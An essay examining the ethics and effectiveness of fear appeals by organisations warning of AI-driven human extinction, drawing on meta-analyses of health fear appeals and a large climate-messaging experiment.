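# The ethics of using fear to raise money and support against existential risks

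## Fear appeals and the organisations that warn of human extinction

A fear appeal is a message meant to arouse fear of a harm and so win support for a recommended response. Health departments have used fear appeals against smoking and drunk driving for decades, and much of the research on fear appeals comes from that work. Organisations that try to prevent human extinction also use fear to recruit supporters, persuade politicians and raise money. Even people who agree about the dangers disagree about whether these organisations should use fear in this way.

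One short example is the front page of ControlAI, a campaign group that lobbies lawmakers in several countries. In August 2026 the page, titled *Superintelligent AI*, carried the headline "Top experts say AI poses an extinction risk on par with nuclear war". Below the headline, it proposed "prohibiting the development of superintelligent AI", which the group defines as AI more powerful than any individual, company or nation. A button marked "Take action" leads to a tool for writing to one's elected representative.

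Researchers divide fear appeals into threat and efficacy. The threat describes how bad the harm is (severity) and how likely it is to affect the audience (susceptibility). Efficacy is the audience's belief that they can take the recommended action (self-efficacy) and that it would work (response efficacy).

ControlAI conveys severity with the word "extinction" and a comparison to nuclear war. It conveys susceptibility by giving a date, "before 2030", and by saying that superintelligent AI built anywhere could kill everyone. Health campaigners have to do more to convey susceptibility. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) quotes two versions of a text on breast cancer. Both told women that one in fourteen would develop the disease, but only one added, "You also run that risk!" A message about extinction hardly needs that sentence, since the threat already includes the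 reader.

The efficacy half is weaker. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, give examples from health and security. A text on tetanus promoted response efficacy by calling the vaccine the most effective way to prevent the disease. A text on cyber-attacks promoted self-efficacy by telling readers that they could "easily" cut their risk with secure passwords and a few other habits. In each case, the act that the reader can perform also reduces the danger. ControlAI recommends a worldwide ban, but it asks readers to message a politician, which almost anyone can do. To link the messages to the ban, the group reports that more than 125 UK lawmakers back its campaign, partly because of "thousands of messages from people like you". That is some evidence that messages win lawmakers' signatures, but much weaker evidence that signatures lead to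 a ban or that a ban would hold everywhere.

### What existential risk means

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a catastrophe that permanently destroys humanity's prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the term standard. His *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) counts early extinction as one of four kinds of existential catastrophe. In the other three, humanity stagnates permanently, puts advanced technology to a terrible and irreversible use, or reaches a good state and later ruins it. The philosopher Hilary Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that the physics of the universe makes human extinction inevitable eventually, so the catastrophe is extinction that comes too early.

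Bostrom uses a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit to explain why he singles out existential risks. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He held that the bigger difference is between the second and the third, because only the third prevents all later generations from existing.

Parfit thought most people would see it the other way round. A reader frightened by a campaign page is probably thinking about their own death or their children's, not the next billion years. So an organisation can recruit people with one concern while its founders care most about another. Some critics find this sinister. Kellis (2025), in *Existential Health Care Ethics*, discusses Mollie Gleiberman's charge that transhumanists, who want to use technology to remake the human species, have repackaged their goals as "existential risk reduction".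 Kellis concedes that some might find this an oversimplification. The charge also doesn't apply to every organisation that warns of extinction, since people can oppose superintelligent AI simply because they want to stay alive.

### Warnings, threats and guilt

Many frightening statements are not fear appeals. The argumentation theorist Douglas Walton proposed three criteria, which Snoeck Henkemans (2001) sets out in *Scare Tactics*, a review of Walton's book. In a fear appeal, the speaker cites an outcome that the audience fears, does so to get the audience to take a particular action, and argues that the action is the way to avoid the outcome.

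A plain warning may describe a threat without asking the reader to act. In 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and public figures signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence declaring that reducing the risk "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It has probably scared a fair number of people. But it contains no specific request to ordinary readers, and the Center said it published the statement because people found such concerns hard to voice. On its donation page, *Help us mitigate AI risks*, the Center repeats the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war and then asks for money. The claim is nearly the same on both pages, but the request makes the donation page much closer to a fear appeal.

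The word "closer" is needed because the donation page may not have been meant to frighten anyone. Its tone is sober, and its writers might well deny any such intent. Walton calls the fear appeal a calculated tactic but also allows that a speaker can make one without intending to, which Snoeck Henkemans reasonably calls inconsistent. A rough practical test is to remove the frightening outcome and see whether there is still a case for acting. Without the threat of extinction, the donation page loses most of its urgency. An advantage of this test is that it doesn't depend on what any reader felt, which researchers seldom know. Only 71 of the 248 studies that Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled measured fear directly.

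A fear appeal differs from a threat made by the speaker, although psychologists also use "threat" for the danger that a message describes. In the everyday sense, a person who makes a threat commits to causing harm unless the hearer complies. *The New Theory of the Underlying Structure of Fear and Threat Appeal* (Walton, 2000) uses this commitment to distinguish the two, since an advertiser who warns of a bad outcome is not promising to cause it. Some statements could be either a threat or simply information, such as "If you can't pay us something, we will have to repossess the car."

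The distinction between a fear appeal and a threat is less clear for AI companies, because a company head who warns that advanced AI could kill everyone is also helping to create that danger. The warning is still not a threat in Walton's sense, since no one is offering to spare humanity in return for obedience. But it is like a cancer warning from a cigarette manufacturer, and audiences can reasonably find it strange.

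Guilt appeals concern the audience's own conduct. According to *A Theory of Guilt Appeals*, people feel guilt when they think they have broken a personal moral norm and harmed someone else. In one experiment, researchers led participants to believe they had damaged an experimenter's camera. Fear concerns a harm that may come, whoever causes it, while guilt is usually about past conduct and motivates people to make amends. The meta-analysis *When guilt works* pooled 26 studies and found a small average effect, which depended partly on whether the audience seemed responsible and whether the message recommended a way to make amends. Most people have done nothing to bring extinction closer, so they have less to feel guilty about. A campaigner can still evoke guilt by asking what readers will tell their grandchildren, and many real appeals probably combine guilt with fear.

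### Who sends these messages, and to whom

According to the extended parallel process model, the standard psychological account of fear appeals, people who feel able to act on a threat respond by reducing the danger, while those who feel unable suppress their fear. The model does not account for the speaker, as Innocenti (2011) argues in *A Normative Pragmatic Model of Making Fear Appeals* after studying Virginia's 1788 debates over the proposed United States Constitution. Delegates forecast disaster and accused their opponents of working on people's apprehensions. They risked being charged with fear-mongering if they raised an alarm and being blamed for failing to warn if they kept quiet.

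In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected the replies. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend), agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Zeteo's writers asked why they had all taken so long to speak out and whether they would give up their shares.

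Hubinger's post was a plain warning because it recommended no action. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, also gave a plain warning when they signed the 2023 statement. Other people then used such warnings to call for action. ControlAI's *Top AI experts say AI poses an extinction risk* displays all three names above a call to prohibit superintelligence, a policy the statement does not mention.

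The other organisations that issue these warnings are non-profits. The Center for AI Safety is a research institute that also does advocacy. PauseAI US, a campaign group, has founded more than 50 local groups across 25 states and trains volunteers to talk to their representatives about human extinction. The Future of Life Institute is a funder that also runs its own campaigns. In an endorsement on ControlAI's front page, its head, Anthony Aguirre, calls uncontrolled AI the most urgent of humanity's great threats. Non-profits also warn of dangers other than AI. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine that covers nuclear and other man-made dangers, ran an advertisement with the words "Our future is at stake" over pictures of wildfires and missile launches, and asked readers to give that day.

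Voters and officials receive different versions of the message, but the two audiences are connected. ControlAI says that it has briefed more than 400 lawmakers in the US, UK, Canada and Germany. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, an evaluation on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that the group began approaching British parliamentarians in December 2024 and that two debates in the House of Lords followed. PauseAI argues that briefings have limits. Its organisers recall a member of the European Parliament who agreed with them but could not act without public support. On that view, alarming voters gives officials the support they need to act.

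Small donors mostly see pages like those of the Center and the Bulletin. Appeals to wealthy donors are harder to observe because many happen in private. PauseAI UK, however, publicly requested core funding on Manifund, a website where projects seek grants. It listed among its accomplishments an open letter signed by more than 60 UK politicians, a conference at the European Parliament and a protest of around 300 people. The request reads more like a job application than a warning, perhaps because people who already accept the danger mainly want to know whether an organisation is competent. Wealthy donors have influence out of proportion to their number, and Kellis thinks that support from some rich technologists explains why one school of thought now dominates discussion of extinction.

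### Why extinction is unlike smoking

Smoking suits a fear appeal unusually well because the danger is real, researchers have measured it, and quitting helps the smoker whatever other smokers do. *Appeal to fear in health care* (Simpson, 2017) reports that tobacco kills about half of its long-term users. It also cites a study that followed British doctors for fifty years and found that quitting at 60 gains about three years of life, while quitting at 30 gains about ten.

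No individual can avert extinction alone. ControlAI says that superintelligent AI must not be created "by anyone, anywhere", so even one country acting by itself would not be enough. The relevant belief is therefore collective efficacy, the belief that a group can take the recommended action and that it would work. Each Virginia delegate could reasonably think that his own vote might decide the result, which depended on about six votes, but someone reading a campaign page along with millions of others cannot think the same of their own action. Bigsby and Albarracín distinguish messages that leave efficacy out from messages that cast doubt on it, and they consider it plausible that the second kind does harm. This is a problem for honest campaigners, because a fully candid account of what one email will achieve comes close to casting that doubt.

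Human extinction also has no track record to study, whereas researchers could count deaths among doctors. Bostrom argues that our long survival is decent evidence that asteroids or volcanoes won't finish us off this century, but that it tells us little about new technologies, which are "threats we have no track record of surviving". The lack of a record doesn't show that they are safe. In Bostrom's example, a cave is unsafe if you can't tell whether a hungry lion lives there. The point is reasonable, but the example relies on prior experience with lions, and we have no such experience with extinction.

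With no record to go on, experts disagree about the probability of extinction far more than doctors disagree about the dangers of cigarettes. Bostrom called estimates of 10–20% for total existential risk this century "fairly typical" among those who had examined the question, but admitted that they rely heavily on subjective judgement and could be far too high or too low. In the September 2026 exchange, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called a 10% chance of extinction from AI reasonable, while Jason Wolfe of OpenAI did not know what number to give. All of these people were worried enough to study the matter or speak up. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton, has called such fears preposterous.

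Finally, the sender may gain from the alarm. Non-profits can win donations and influence, and AI companies can win attention, since saying that a product might end the world makes it sound powerful. Coxon insisted that the warnings were not a marketing stunt. Drake Thomas, also of Anthropic, wrote that he would give up his equity for a 1% better chance of survival. Zeteo answered by pointing to the company's planned stock market flotation. The same problem arises in health. Simpson mainly criticises chiropractors who frighten patients about a spinal condition, "subluxation", and then sell the treatment without evidence for it. But a smoker who doubts the health department's motives can look up the death rates, whereas someone who doubts ControlAI's or Anthropic's motives has nothing equivalent to check and must judge the speaker instead.

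Using fear to warn people about extinction raises four questions. Does it work when the audience can do so little alone? Is the fear warranted when experts disagree so widely? Is the method fair to an audience that can check almost none of the claims? Who is harmed if the alarm turns out to be false, and who is harmed if it turns out to be true?

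## What public health experiments found about fear

Most of what researchers know about fear as a tool of persuasion comes from health campaigns, and the argument over it began with a 1953 experiment on dental hygiene. The psychologists Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach gave high-school students one of three versions of a 15-minute illustrated lecture. According to a summary in *Attitude and Opinion Change*, all three versions contained the same facts about tooth decay and the same advice, and differed only in the intensity of the fear appeal. Students followed the advice more after the mild version than after the most frightening one. Three decades later, Boster and Mongeau's *Fear-Arousing Persuasive Messages* still treated this result as half of a paradox.

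According to Simpson, Janis and Feshbach described three ways people defend themselves against an alarming message. People may stop paying attention, turn on the speaker and reject the arguments, or avoid the message by forgetting it, losing interest or playing down the danger.

Other psychologists soon got the opposite result. According to *Psychic defenses against high fear appeals*, Howard Leventhal and his colleagues persuaded more Yale seniors to get free tetanus shots with a high-fear message than with a moderate one, and a team led by Insko also found that high-fear messages worked better than low-fear ones. The article also mentions researchers who tried to frighten Air Force recruits about dental hygiene, but whose messages did not produce different amounts of fear even though they were meant to.

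### A smoker in the extended parallel process model

In 1992 Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model to explain why fear appeals sometimes work, sometimes do nothing and sometimes make people behave worse. It builds on an earlier model by Leventhal. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* (Carey, McDermott and Sarma, 2013) explains the model clearly.

Suppose a woman who smokes a pack a day sees an advertisement about a man dying of lung cancer. She first judges whether lung cancer is serious and whether she could get it. If she thinks it only happens to people who smoke more than she does, she feels little fear, gives the advertisement no more thought, and does nothing.

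If a smoker decides that the danger is serious and applies to her, she becomes afraid and then judges what she can do about it. Her efficacy is high if she believes that quitting at forty would still add years to her life (response efficacy) and that she could quit, because her sister managed it with nicotine patches (self-efficacy). She then focuses on the danger and how to reduce it, so she buys patches and picks a date to quit. Witte called this danger control. More fear is useful to her, at least up to a point, because it gives her a stronger reason to do something she already thinks is possible.

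The same woman would have low efficacy if she had tried to quit four times and suspected that the damage was already done. She would be just as frightened but would see no way to reduce the danger, so she would reduce her fear instead, by looking away from the advertisement, telling herself that her grandfather smoked until he was ninety, or getting angry with the health department for nagging. Witte called this fear control, and it closely resembles the defences that Janis and Feshbach described. A more frightening advertisement would only give her more fear to suppress, and she may end up smoking as much as before, or more.

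The model is plausible and could explain the early results, since getting one free injection is easier than looking after one's teeth every day. But researchers can also use it to explain any campaign's success or failure afterwards, by assuming that the audience had high efficacy if the campaign worked and low efficacy if it didn't. A proper test has to vary threat and efficacy separately in the same experiment and measure what people do. Researchers have run very few experiments like that.

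### What an effect size of 0.29 means

Single experiments contradict each other, so researchers pool them in meta-analyses, which convert the results to a common scale and average them. The usual scale in this field is the effect size d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals differ. Suppose smokers rate their intention to quit from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 20 points. If those who saw a frightening message average 56 and the others average 50, the difference is 6 points, so d is 6/20, or 0.3.

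For the largest meta-analysis of fear appeals, Tannenbaum and colleagues found 430 articles that might qualify and kept 127, which covered 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Every study was an experiment in which one group saw a more frightening message than the other. The average effect was 0.29, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.35.

If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.29 means that about 61% of people who see the frightening message score above the average of those who do not, compared with 50% if the message did nothing. Tannenbaum and colleagues' conversion formula gives a similar estimate for yes-or-no acts: if 10% of people would have acted anyway, about 16% would act after seeing the message. So the message changes how some people respond, but most respond much as they would have without it.

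Tannenbaum and colleagues also looked at what made messages more effective. Messages with an efficacy statement had an average effect of 0.43, compared with 0.21 for those without one. Messages that recommended a one-time action, such as getting a vaccination, also averaged 0.43, while those about repeated behaviour, such as exercise, averaged 0.21. Messages that stressed both how likely the harm was to reach the audience and how bad it would be averaged 0.39, compared with 0.23 for those that stressed only how bad it would be.

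On the old question from 1953, they found that neither side was right. Only 21 samples allowed a comparison of high fear with moderate fear, and the average difference was −0.05, indistinguishable from zero. One of those samples showed an oddly large effect for a single leaflet or lecture. In a vaccination experiment that Leventhal's team published in 1965, high fear did worse than moderate fear by 2.58 standard deviations among people who had already had the vaccine, in groups of about thirty. But a simple average of the other twenty samples is about 0.06, so leaving it out wouldn't change the conclusion. Past a moderate level, extra fear seems to add nothing and do no general harm.

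The average across 14 dental hygiene samples was 0.06, again no clear effect. Janis and Feshbach may have picked a subject on which fear doesn't work very well.

### Two reviews that seem to disagree about backfire

Witte and Allen (2000), in *A meta-analysis of fear appeals*, concluded that strong fear appeals persuade people more than weak ones. They reported the most behaviour change when a strong fear appeal came with a high-efficacy message, and the most defensiveness when it came with a low-efficacy message, as Witte's model predicts. However, Bigsby and Albarracín point out that Witte and Allen tested the combination of threat and efficacy with an ordinary analysis of variance instead of the version designed for meta-analysis.

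*Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) used much stricter criteria for including studies. It accepted only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently, so that, for example, some people got high threat with high efficacy and others got high threat with low efficacy. The experiments also had to measure behaviour, because what people say they will do is a poor substitute. Only six studies from decades of research on fear appeals qualified. Threat improved behaviour when efficacy was high, with an effect of 0.31. When efficacy was low, the effect was −0.31, meaning that the frightened group behaved worse, but with so few studies that figure was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

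Tannenbaum and colleagues reported two years later that they had found no circumstances at all in which fear appeals backfire, that is, move people away from what the message recommends. Many people took the two reviews to be in flat contradiction. They look much closer once the outcomes are separated, as Brewer, Hall and Noar (2018), in *Pictorial cigarette pack warnings increase quitting*, did:

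| Review | Outcome | Effect with efficacy | Effect without efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | Attitudes | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | Intentions | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | Behaviour | 0.43 | 0.14 (not significant) |
| Peters and colleagues | Behaviour | 0.31 | −0.31 (not significant) |

Both reviews found that fear had a positive effect on behaviour with efficacy and no reliable effect without it. Much of the apparent conflict between them arises because Tannenbaum and colleagues included attitudes and intentions, which Peters and colleagues left out. People can change their opinion of smoking, or say they intend to quit, without quitting.

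The reviews also mean different things by "without efficacy". Tannenbaum and colleagues sorted messages by whether they contained an efficacy statement. A message without one might still reach people who already knew they could act, such as someone who reads a frightening leaflet about tetanus and knows that vaccines exist. Peters and colleagues used experiments that deliberately set efficacy high or low, sometimes by telling people that the recommended action works poorly. In one experiment that Bigsby and Albarracín describe, women in the low-efficacy group read that breast self-examinations were difficult and less effective at detecting cancer. Such a message puts readers in a position much closer to the despairing smoker's than a message that only leaves out efficacy.

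The two reviews don't settle whether fear backfires on people who feel helpless. Brewer and colleagues go too far when they say that the reviews "demonstrate that fear appeals without efficacy statements do not backfire". An estimate of −0.31 from six studies can't demonstrate either harm or its absence, and it is as large as the benefit that the same six studies found under high efficacy. The larger review makes a general backfire unlikely, since its average effect on behaviour without an efficacy statement was slightly positive. But it provides little evidence about people who are convinced that nothing they do will help.

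Albarracín said in the University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015) that there are "no identifiable circumstances" in which fear appeals backfire, but this does not mean that they never do. The review's results varied from one sample to the next far more than chance would produce. A rough calculation from its published figures, assuming that the true effects follow a bell curve, puts about a quarter of them below zero. Differences in design probably account for some of the spread, but the calculation still suggests that some frightening messages backfire and that nobody has worked out how to identify them in advance.

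Fear appeals do sometimes backfire in single experiments. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes one in which Nyhan and colleagues showed people images of sick children to make the risks of not vaccinating more vivid. The images increased belief in the false claim that vaccines cause autism.

### The dispute since 2018

Kok, Peters and colleagues (2018), the Dutch group behind the six-study review, concluded in *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence* that the evidence "does not support positive effects of fear appeals" and complained that health psychologists were promoting them anyway. The title calls confidence in fear appeals a "false belief". Seven commentaries followed, several of them hostile. Health organisations also disagreed. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* notes that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours fear appeals, while the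 Drug Free Action Alliance, an American prevention group, considers them ineffective.

Kok's group had said that there was no convincing evidence for picture warnings on cigarette packs, and it could cite only one experiment on behaviour, with 56 participants. The best new evidence came from Brewer and colleagues, who later randomly assigned 2,149 smokers in two US cities to carry packs with either picture warnings or the existing text warnings for four weeks. The smokers with picture warnings were more likely to skip cigarettes, to try to quit and to stay off cigarettes for at least a week. Their packs had no quit-line number and no message telling smokers that they could quit.

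This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks fear needs an efficacy message, but a smaller one for the model itself, which concerns what people believe rather than what the message contains. Many smokers may already think they can quit. In *What constitutes evidence that fear appeals have positive effects on health behaviour*, Malouff (2018) also disagreed with Kok's group about how much self-efficacy smokers have. In Brewer's trial, the pictures even raised smokers' confidence slightly.

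The trial also differs from most fear appeals in ways that probably helped. A pack-a-day smoker saw the warning about 600 times, always when reaching for a cigarette, while people in a typical experiment see one message in a laboratory. The pictures worked partly through fear, but also through disgust and sadness. They did not change how risky the smokers thought smoking was. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the pictures worked by constantly reminding people of something they already knew.

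The sceptics' case is strongest on driving. Carey and colleagues pooled 13 experiments with 3,044 people who saw threatening road-safety messages or belonged to a control group. The messages frightened people, with a correlation of 0.64 between seeing one and feeling fear (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The correlation with driving was 0.03, and the experiments measured driving through stated intentions, simulator speeds or reactions to video clips. Perhaps most drivers think they already drive safely, so the advice seems to be for someone else.

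Newer reviews have shifted the argument from whether efficacy matters to which kind matters. In *Sixty years of fear appeal research*, the sceptics had argued that campaigns should build people's confidence in the recommended action and "especially self-efficacy", the belief that they can carry it out. Bigsby and Albarracín examined the two kinds separately in 2022, using 158 comparisons and 19,736 people. Fear appeals did better when they said that the recommended action works, but telling people that they were capable of it made no difference. Casting doubt on whether the action works also made no measurable difference, although Bigsby and Albarracín had thought it might do harm.

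The finding about self-efficacy is surprising, and the limits of what messages can do may partly explain it. People can easily disbelieve a message that says "you can easily do this," whereas they can accept a fact about a vaccine on a doctor's authority. The finding is also not fully independent of the large 2015 review, because Albarracín worked on both analyses and the new one reused more than half of the review's samples. The disagreement hasn't ended. *Appeals, Fear* (2022), an encyclopedia entry from the same year, still states that meta-analyses show fear appeals to be effective only when perceived efficacy is high.

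The pandemic prompted many new experiments. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* (Limbu and Huhmann, 2024) reviewed 54 articles, most of them about COVID-19. Of the 38 that measured intention to get vaccinated, 18 found that fear had a significant positive effect, and four found a negligible or negative one. Studies in non-Western countries found an effect more often (82%) than those in Western countries (35%). Counting studies this way is cruder than averaging their effect sizes, because a small study can miss a real effect. Many of the studies also compared "you will get sick without the vaccine" with "you will stay healthy with it", which is a fairly gentle fear appeal. But the results were mixed even though vaccination is a single, effective and often free act, which makes it a very favourable case for using fear.

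### How little of this is about fear or behaviour

Only one of those 54 articles measured whether anyone got vaccinated. In that experiment, Sato and Takasaki used a flipchart about tetanus, with or without frightening content, and found no difference in how many people took the vaccine, which fits poorly with the Yale study.

The older research has the same gap. By Brewer and colleagues' count, Tannenbaum and colleagues had attitude results from 110 samples, intention results from 161 and behaviour results from only 70. Some of the behaviour was self-reported. Limbu and Huhmann cite meta-analyses in which intentions explain only 28% of the variation in behaviour.

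Most researchers also didn't measure fear itself, so nobody knows whether their messages frightened people, disgusted them or just gave them information. Tannenbaum and colleagues call this "a serious limitation" and say that they studied frightening messages, not fear. In the 71 samples where researchers did ask people how afraid they were, the messages raised fear by a full standard deviation, over three times the average effect on persuasion, so a large increase in fear came with a modest increase in persuasion.

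The participants were also unusually young, with an average age under 23. The average effect was 0.34 among university students and 0.14 in samples from the general population. The confidence intervals overlap slightly, so the difference could be due to chance. If it isn't, the headline figure of 0.29 is about double the effect a campaign should expect on the public.

### Messages that mention death

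Tests of terror management theory are also relevant, because any message about extinction is a message about death. The theory holds that people who are reminded of their own mortality protect themselves by boosting their self-esteem. A young man who takes pride in driving fast might therefore respond to a film about fatal crashes by driving faster.

Tannenbaum and colleagues tested three predictions from the theory, using the 89 samples in which the message mentioned death. According to the theory, mentioning death should help when the recommended behaviour boosts self-esteem, as dieting may, and hurt when the message asks people to give up something that boosts self-esteem, such as tanning. Messages about death should also work better after a delay, once people have finished pushing the thought away. The data supported none of these predictions.

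That result doesn't quite refute the theory. Messages that asked people to give up a source of self-esteem had an average effect of −0.11 when they mentioned death and 0.48 when they did not, a gap in the direction the theory predicts. But the second figure rests on six samples, and its confidence interval runs from 0.00 to 0.96. Tannenbaum and colleagues could also check only whether the word "death" appeared in whatever text the original articles had printed. The tests give no good reason to think that mentioning death ruins a message, and they don't show that people respond to the death of everyone as they do to their own.

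### What could carry over to giving money or backing a law

None of these reviews reports a separate result for donations or for support for laws. The 2015 review included a few experiments on related subjects, such as election campaigns, appeals to help other people and support for policies against speeding, but it gives no average for them. The closest category is "environment/society", where 13 samples had an average effect of 0.24. The interval ran from 0.02 to 0.45, so the true figure could be close to zero or considerably higher than the overall average.

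The finding that fear works better at prompting one-off acts than repeated ones is the most likely to apply to existential-risk campaigns. Donating once or writing to a politician is more like getting a vaccination than giving up cigarettes, and a web page can put the button for doing it right below the warning. Existential-risk organisations may therefore have an easier task than anti-smoking campaigners. The advantage shrinks if they want monthly donors or regular volunteers. The finding also comes from comparing different studies, so something else about vaccination messages could explain it.

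The finding that high fear works no better than moderate fear probably applies to appeals about existential risks too, since nothing about it seems specific to health. An organisation that has already told readers they could all die is unlikely to raise more money by describing how they would die. The finding on susceptibility gives campaigners a reason to talk about dangers within the reader's lifetime. A message about the loss of distant future generations describes a severe harm that will never affect the reader, and in the health experiments, messages that stressed only severity were less effective on average.

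In the 2022 analysis, the only efficacy information that helped was about response efficacy, or whether the recommended action works. Campaigns like ControlAI's find this kind of information hardest to supply. Campaigners might do better to cite any evidence they have that earlier letters changed a vote, or that earlier donations paid for something useful, than to tell readers how easy it is to act. Messages that cast doubt on the recommended action did not do measurably worse, which is mildly encouraging for honest campaigners, though we can only guess whether that would hold for a danger this large.

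The effect size is the riskiest finding to apply to fundraising. If 1% of readers would donate anyway, an effect of 0.29 would raise that to about 1.7%, a large gain for a fundraiser. An effect of 0.14, the average both for the general public and for behaviour when the message has no efficacy statement, would raise it to about 1.3%. Both estimates depend on people giving money to prevent a shared catastrophe for much the same reasons that they protect their own health. But quitting smoking lowers a person's own risk, whereas donating leaves the donor about as exposed to the danger as before.

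## What climate research found about fear of a shared danger

Climate change is a closer comparison for extinction than smoking is, because everyone shares the danger and one person's action barely changes it. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, describe an experiment in which tens of thousands of people in 63 countries could do a tedious task to have trees planted at the researchers' expense. They earned 333,333 trees, which, once grown, should absorb about as much carbon dioxide each year as comes from supplying energy to 1,260 American homes, roughly one small town.

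The comparison between climate change and extinction risks has limits. Climate change has already begun, so campaigners can show photographs of it, and most people believe in it. It also comes in degrees, so a campaign against emissions that only half succeeds still leaves the world cooler than it would have been. A campaign against extinction can at best make extinction less likely, and nobody will be able to see the reduction.

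### Eleven messages in 63 countries

Vlasceanu and colleagues invited researchers around the world to propose messages that might increase support for climate action, and settled on eleven. They collected answers between July 2022 and July 2023 and analysed those of 59,440 people. A control group read a passage from *Great Expectations*. Everyone else got one of these at random:

| Message | What participants read or did |
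|---|---|
| Negative emotions | Read about the worst consequences of climate change, with pictures |
| Psychological distance | Read about recent disasters in their region and wrote about how climate change would affect them |
| Future self | Wrote a letter to themselves from the year 2030 |
| Letter to the future | Wrote to a child who would read the letter as an adult in about 2055 |
| Collective action | Read about successful campaigns and the recovery of the ozone layer |
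| Working together | Read a flier inviting them to join in with others, then answered 15 questions about it |
| Changing norms | Read that more and more people are taking action |
| Public opinion | Guessed how many people in their country call climate change an emergency, then saw the real figure |
| Scientific consensus | Read that 99% of climate scientists agree that humans are the main cause |
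| Patriotism | Read that protecting nature protects their country's way of life |
| National loyalty | Read that their nation can rise to any challenge, and saw its flag |

The negative-emotion message was the plainest attempt to frighten people. It told readers who worried mainly about polar bears and rising seas that they were "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible". Vlasceanu and colleagues mention facts, pictures and questions about the reader's feelings in describing it, but no recommended action, so it seems to have presented a threat without giving readers a sense that they could do anything about it.

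The study measured four outcomes. Participants rated from 0 to 100 their belief in statements such as "Climate change is a global emergency" and their support for nine policies, including carbon taxes and better public transport. They said whether they would share on social media a tip about eating less meat and dairy. They could also plant up to eight trees, one for each page of 60 numbers on which they picked out those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. They could stop at any time.

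Most of the effects were small. The message about nearby disasters raised belief the most, by 2.3 points, and the letter to a child raised policy support the most, by 2.6 points. The study's largest effect by far was on sharing, where the frightening message made people 12.1% more willing to post the tip.

That result is weaker than it looks, because agreeing to share a post about dairy takes almost no effort, and Vlasceanu and colleagues measured willingness to share, not what people's friends eventually saw. They also had to leave out the third of participants who did not use social media. Still, an organisation that mainly wants people to pass on its message has some reason to think fear will help.

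The frightening message did not reduce support for climate policies on average, but it did reduce support among people whose initial belief in climate change was low or moderate, up to about 65 on the 100-point scale. That range includes sceptics, whom Vlasceanu and colleagues define as those below 35, and people who had not made up their minds. Yet the same message made even sceptics more willing to share the tip about food. Perhaps a sceptic can find the tip interesting while suspecting that the frightening material is meant to win support for a carbon tax.

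This is better evidence of backfire than the health reviews provided because it comes from a very large randomised experiment. However, the researchers did not measure participants' beliefs before showing them the message, so they had to estimate those beliefs with a statistical model from what people said afterwards. Average belief was 85.7, so the backfire concerned a minority of the sample. That minority could still be the relevant audience for a group warning about a danger that most people it addresses have not yet accepted.

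### Why frightened people planted fewer trees

None of the eleven messages increased tree planting. Four appeared to reduce it: the frightening message, the one about nearby disasters, the flier about working together and the letter to a child. There are more ordinary explanations for this apparent drop than fear making people give up.

The best explanation for why some messages reduced tree planting is that they took the longest. Participants planted trees by ticking numbers at the end of the survey, and people who have already spent several minutes on a survey have less patience for that task. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time each person had spent on the message, some of the losses remained, but five messages, not including the frightening one, now increased planting. The adjustment is imperfect because people who read slowly and carefully are probably also more willing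 to do a boring task, and no statistical correction can completely separate the effect of time from the effect of being a careful reader.

A later American experiment supports the time explanation. Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026), in *A megastudy of behavioral interventions to catalyze public, political, and financial climate advocacy*, gave people a series of opportunities to act, in random order, and found that participation fell steadily the later an opportunity came. They also reused the letter to a child. According to Goldwert and Vlasceanu's supplement, people who had just written that letter were slightly less likely than the control group to write to their representative in support of climate action. Having already written one letter probably explains the difference.

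Another possibility is that people who had just supported a policy or agreed to share a post felt they had already done enough. Vlasceanu and colleagues found that people who supported policies more strongly also planted more trees, in all twelve groups. That doesn't rule out this explanation, because people who care more about the climate would do more of both anyway, and each of them might still have planted more trees if nobody had asked about policies first.

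The explanation most relevant to fear is futility, which Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest but did not test. Someone who has just read about unbearable terrors may feel that planting a few trees is pointless. This could explain why the frightening message and the one about nearby disasters reduced planting. It explains much less well why the cheerful flier about working together also reduced it.

Planting also had more room to fall than to rise, since 53% of the control group had earned all eight trees. Time probably explains much of the loss, and the experiment cannot show whether fear adds to it. This matters to campaigners either way, because real readers also run out of patience, and a long, harrowing page may leave them with too little attention for the donation form at the bottom.

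### Experiments on hope and other emotions

Many people who worry about climate fear appeals recommend hope instead. In *The Wages of Fear*, a defence of fear, McQueen (2018) replies that hope has serious motivational drawbacks too. The experiments suggest that hope has little effect, good or bad.

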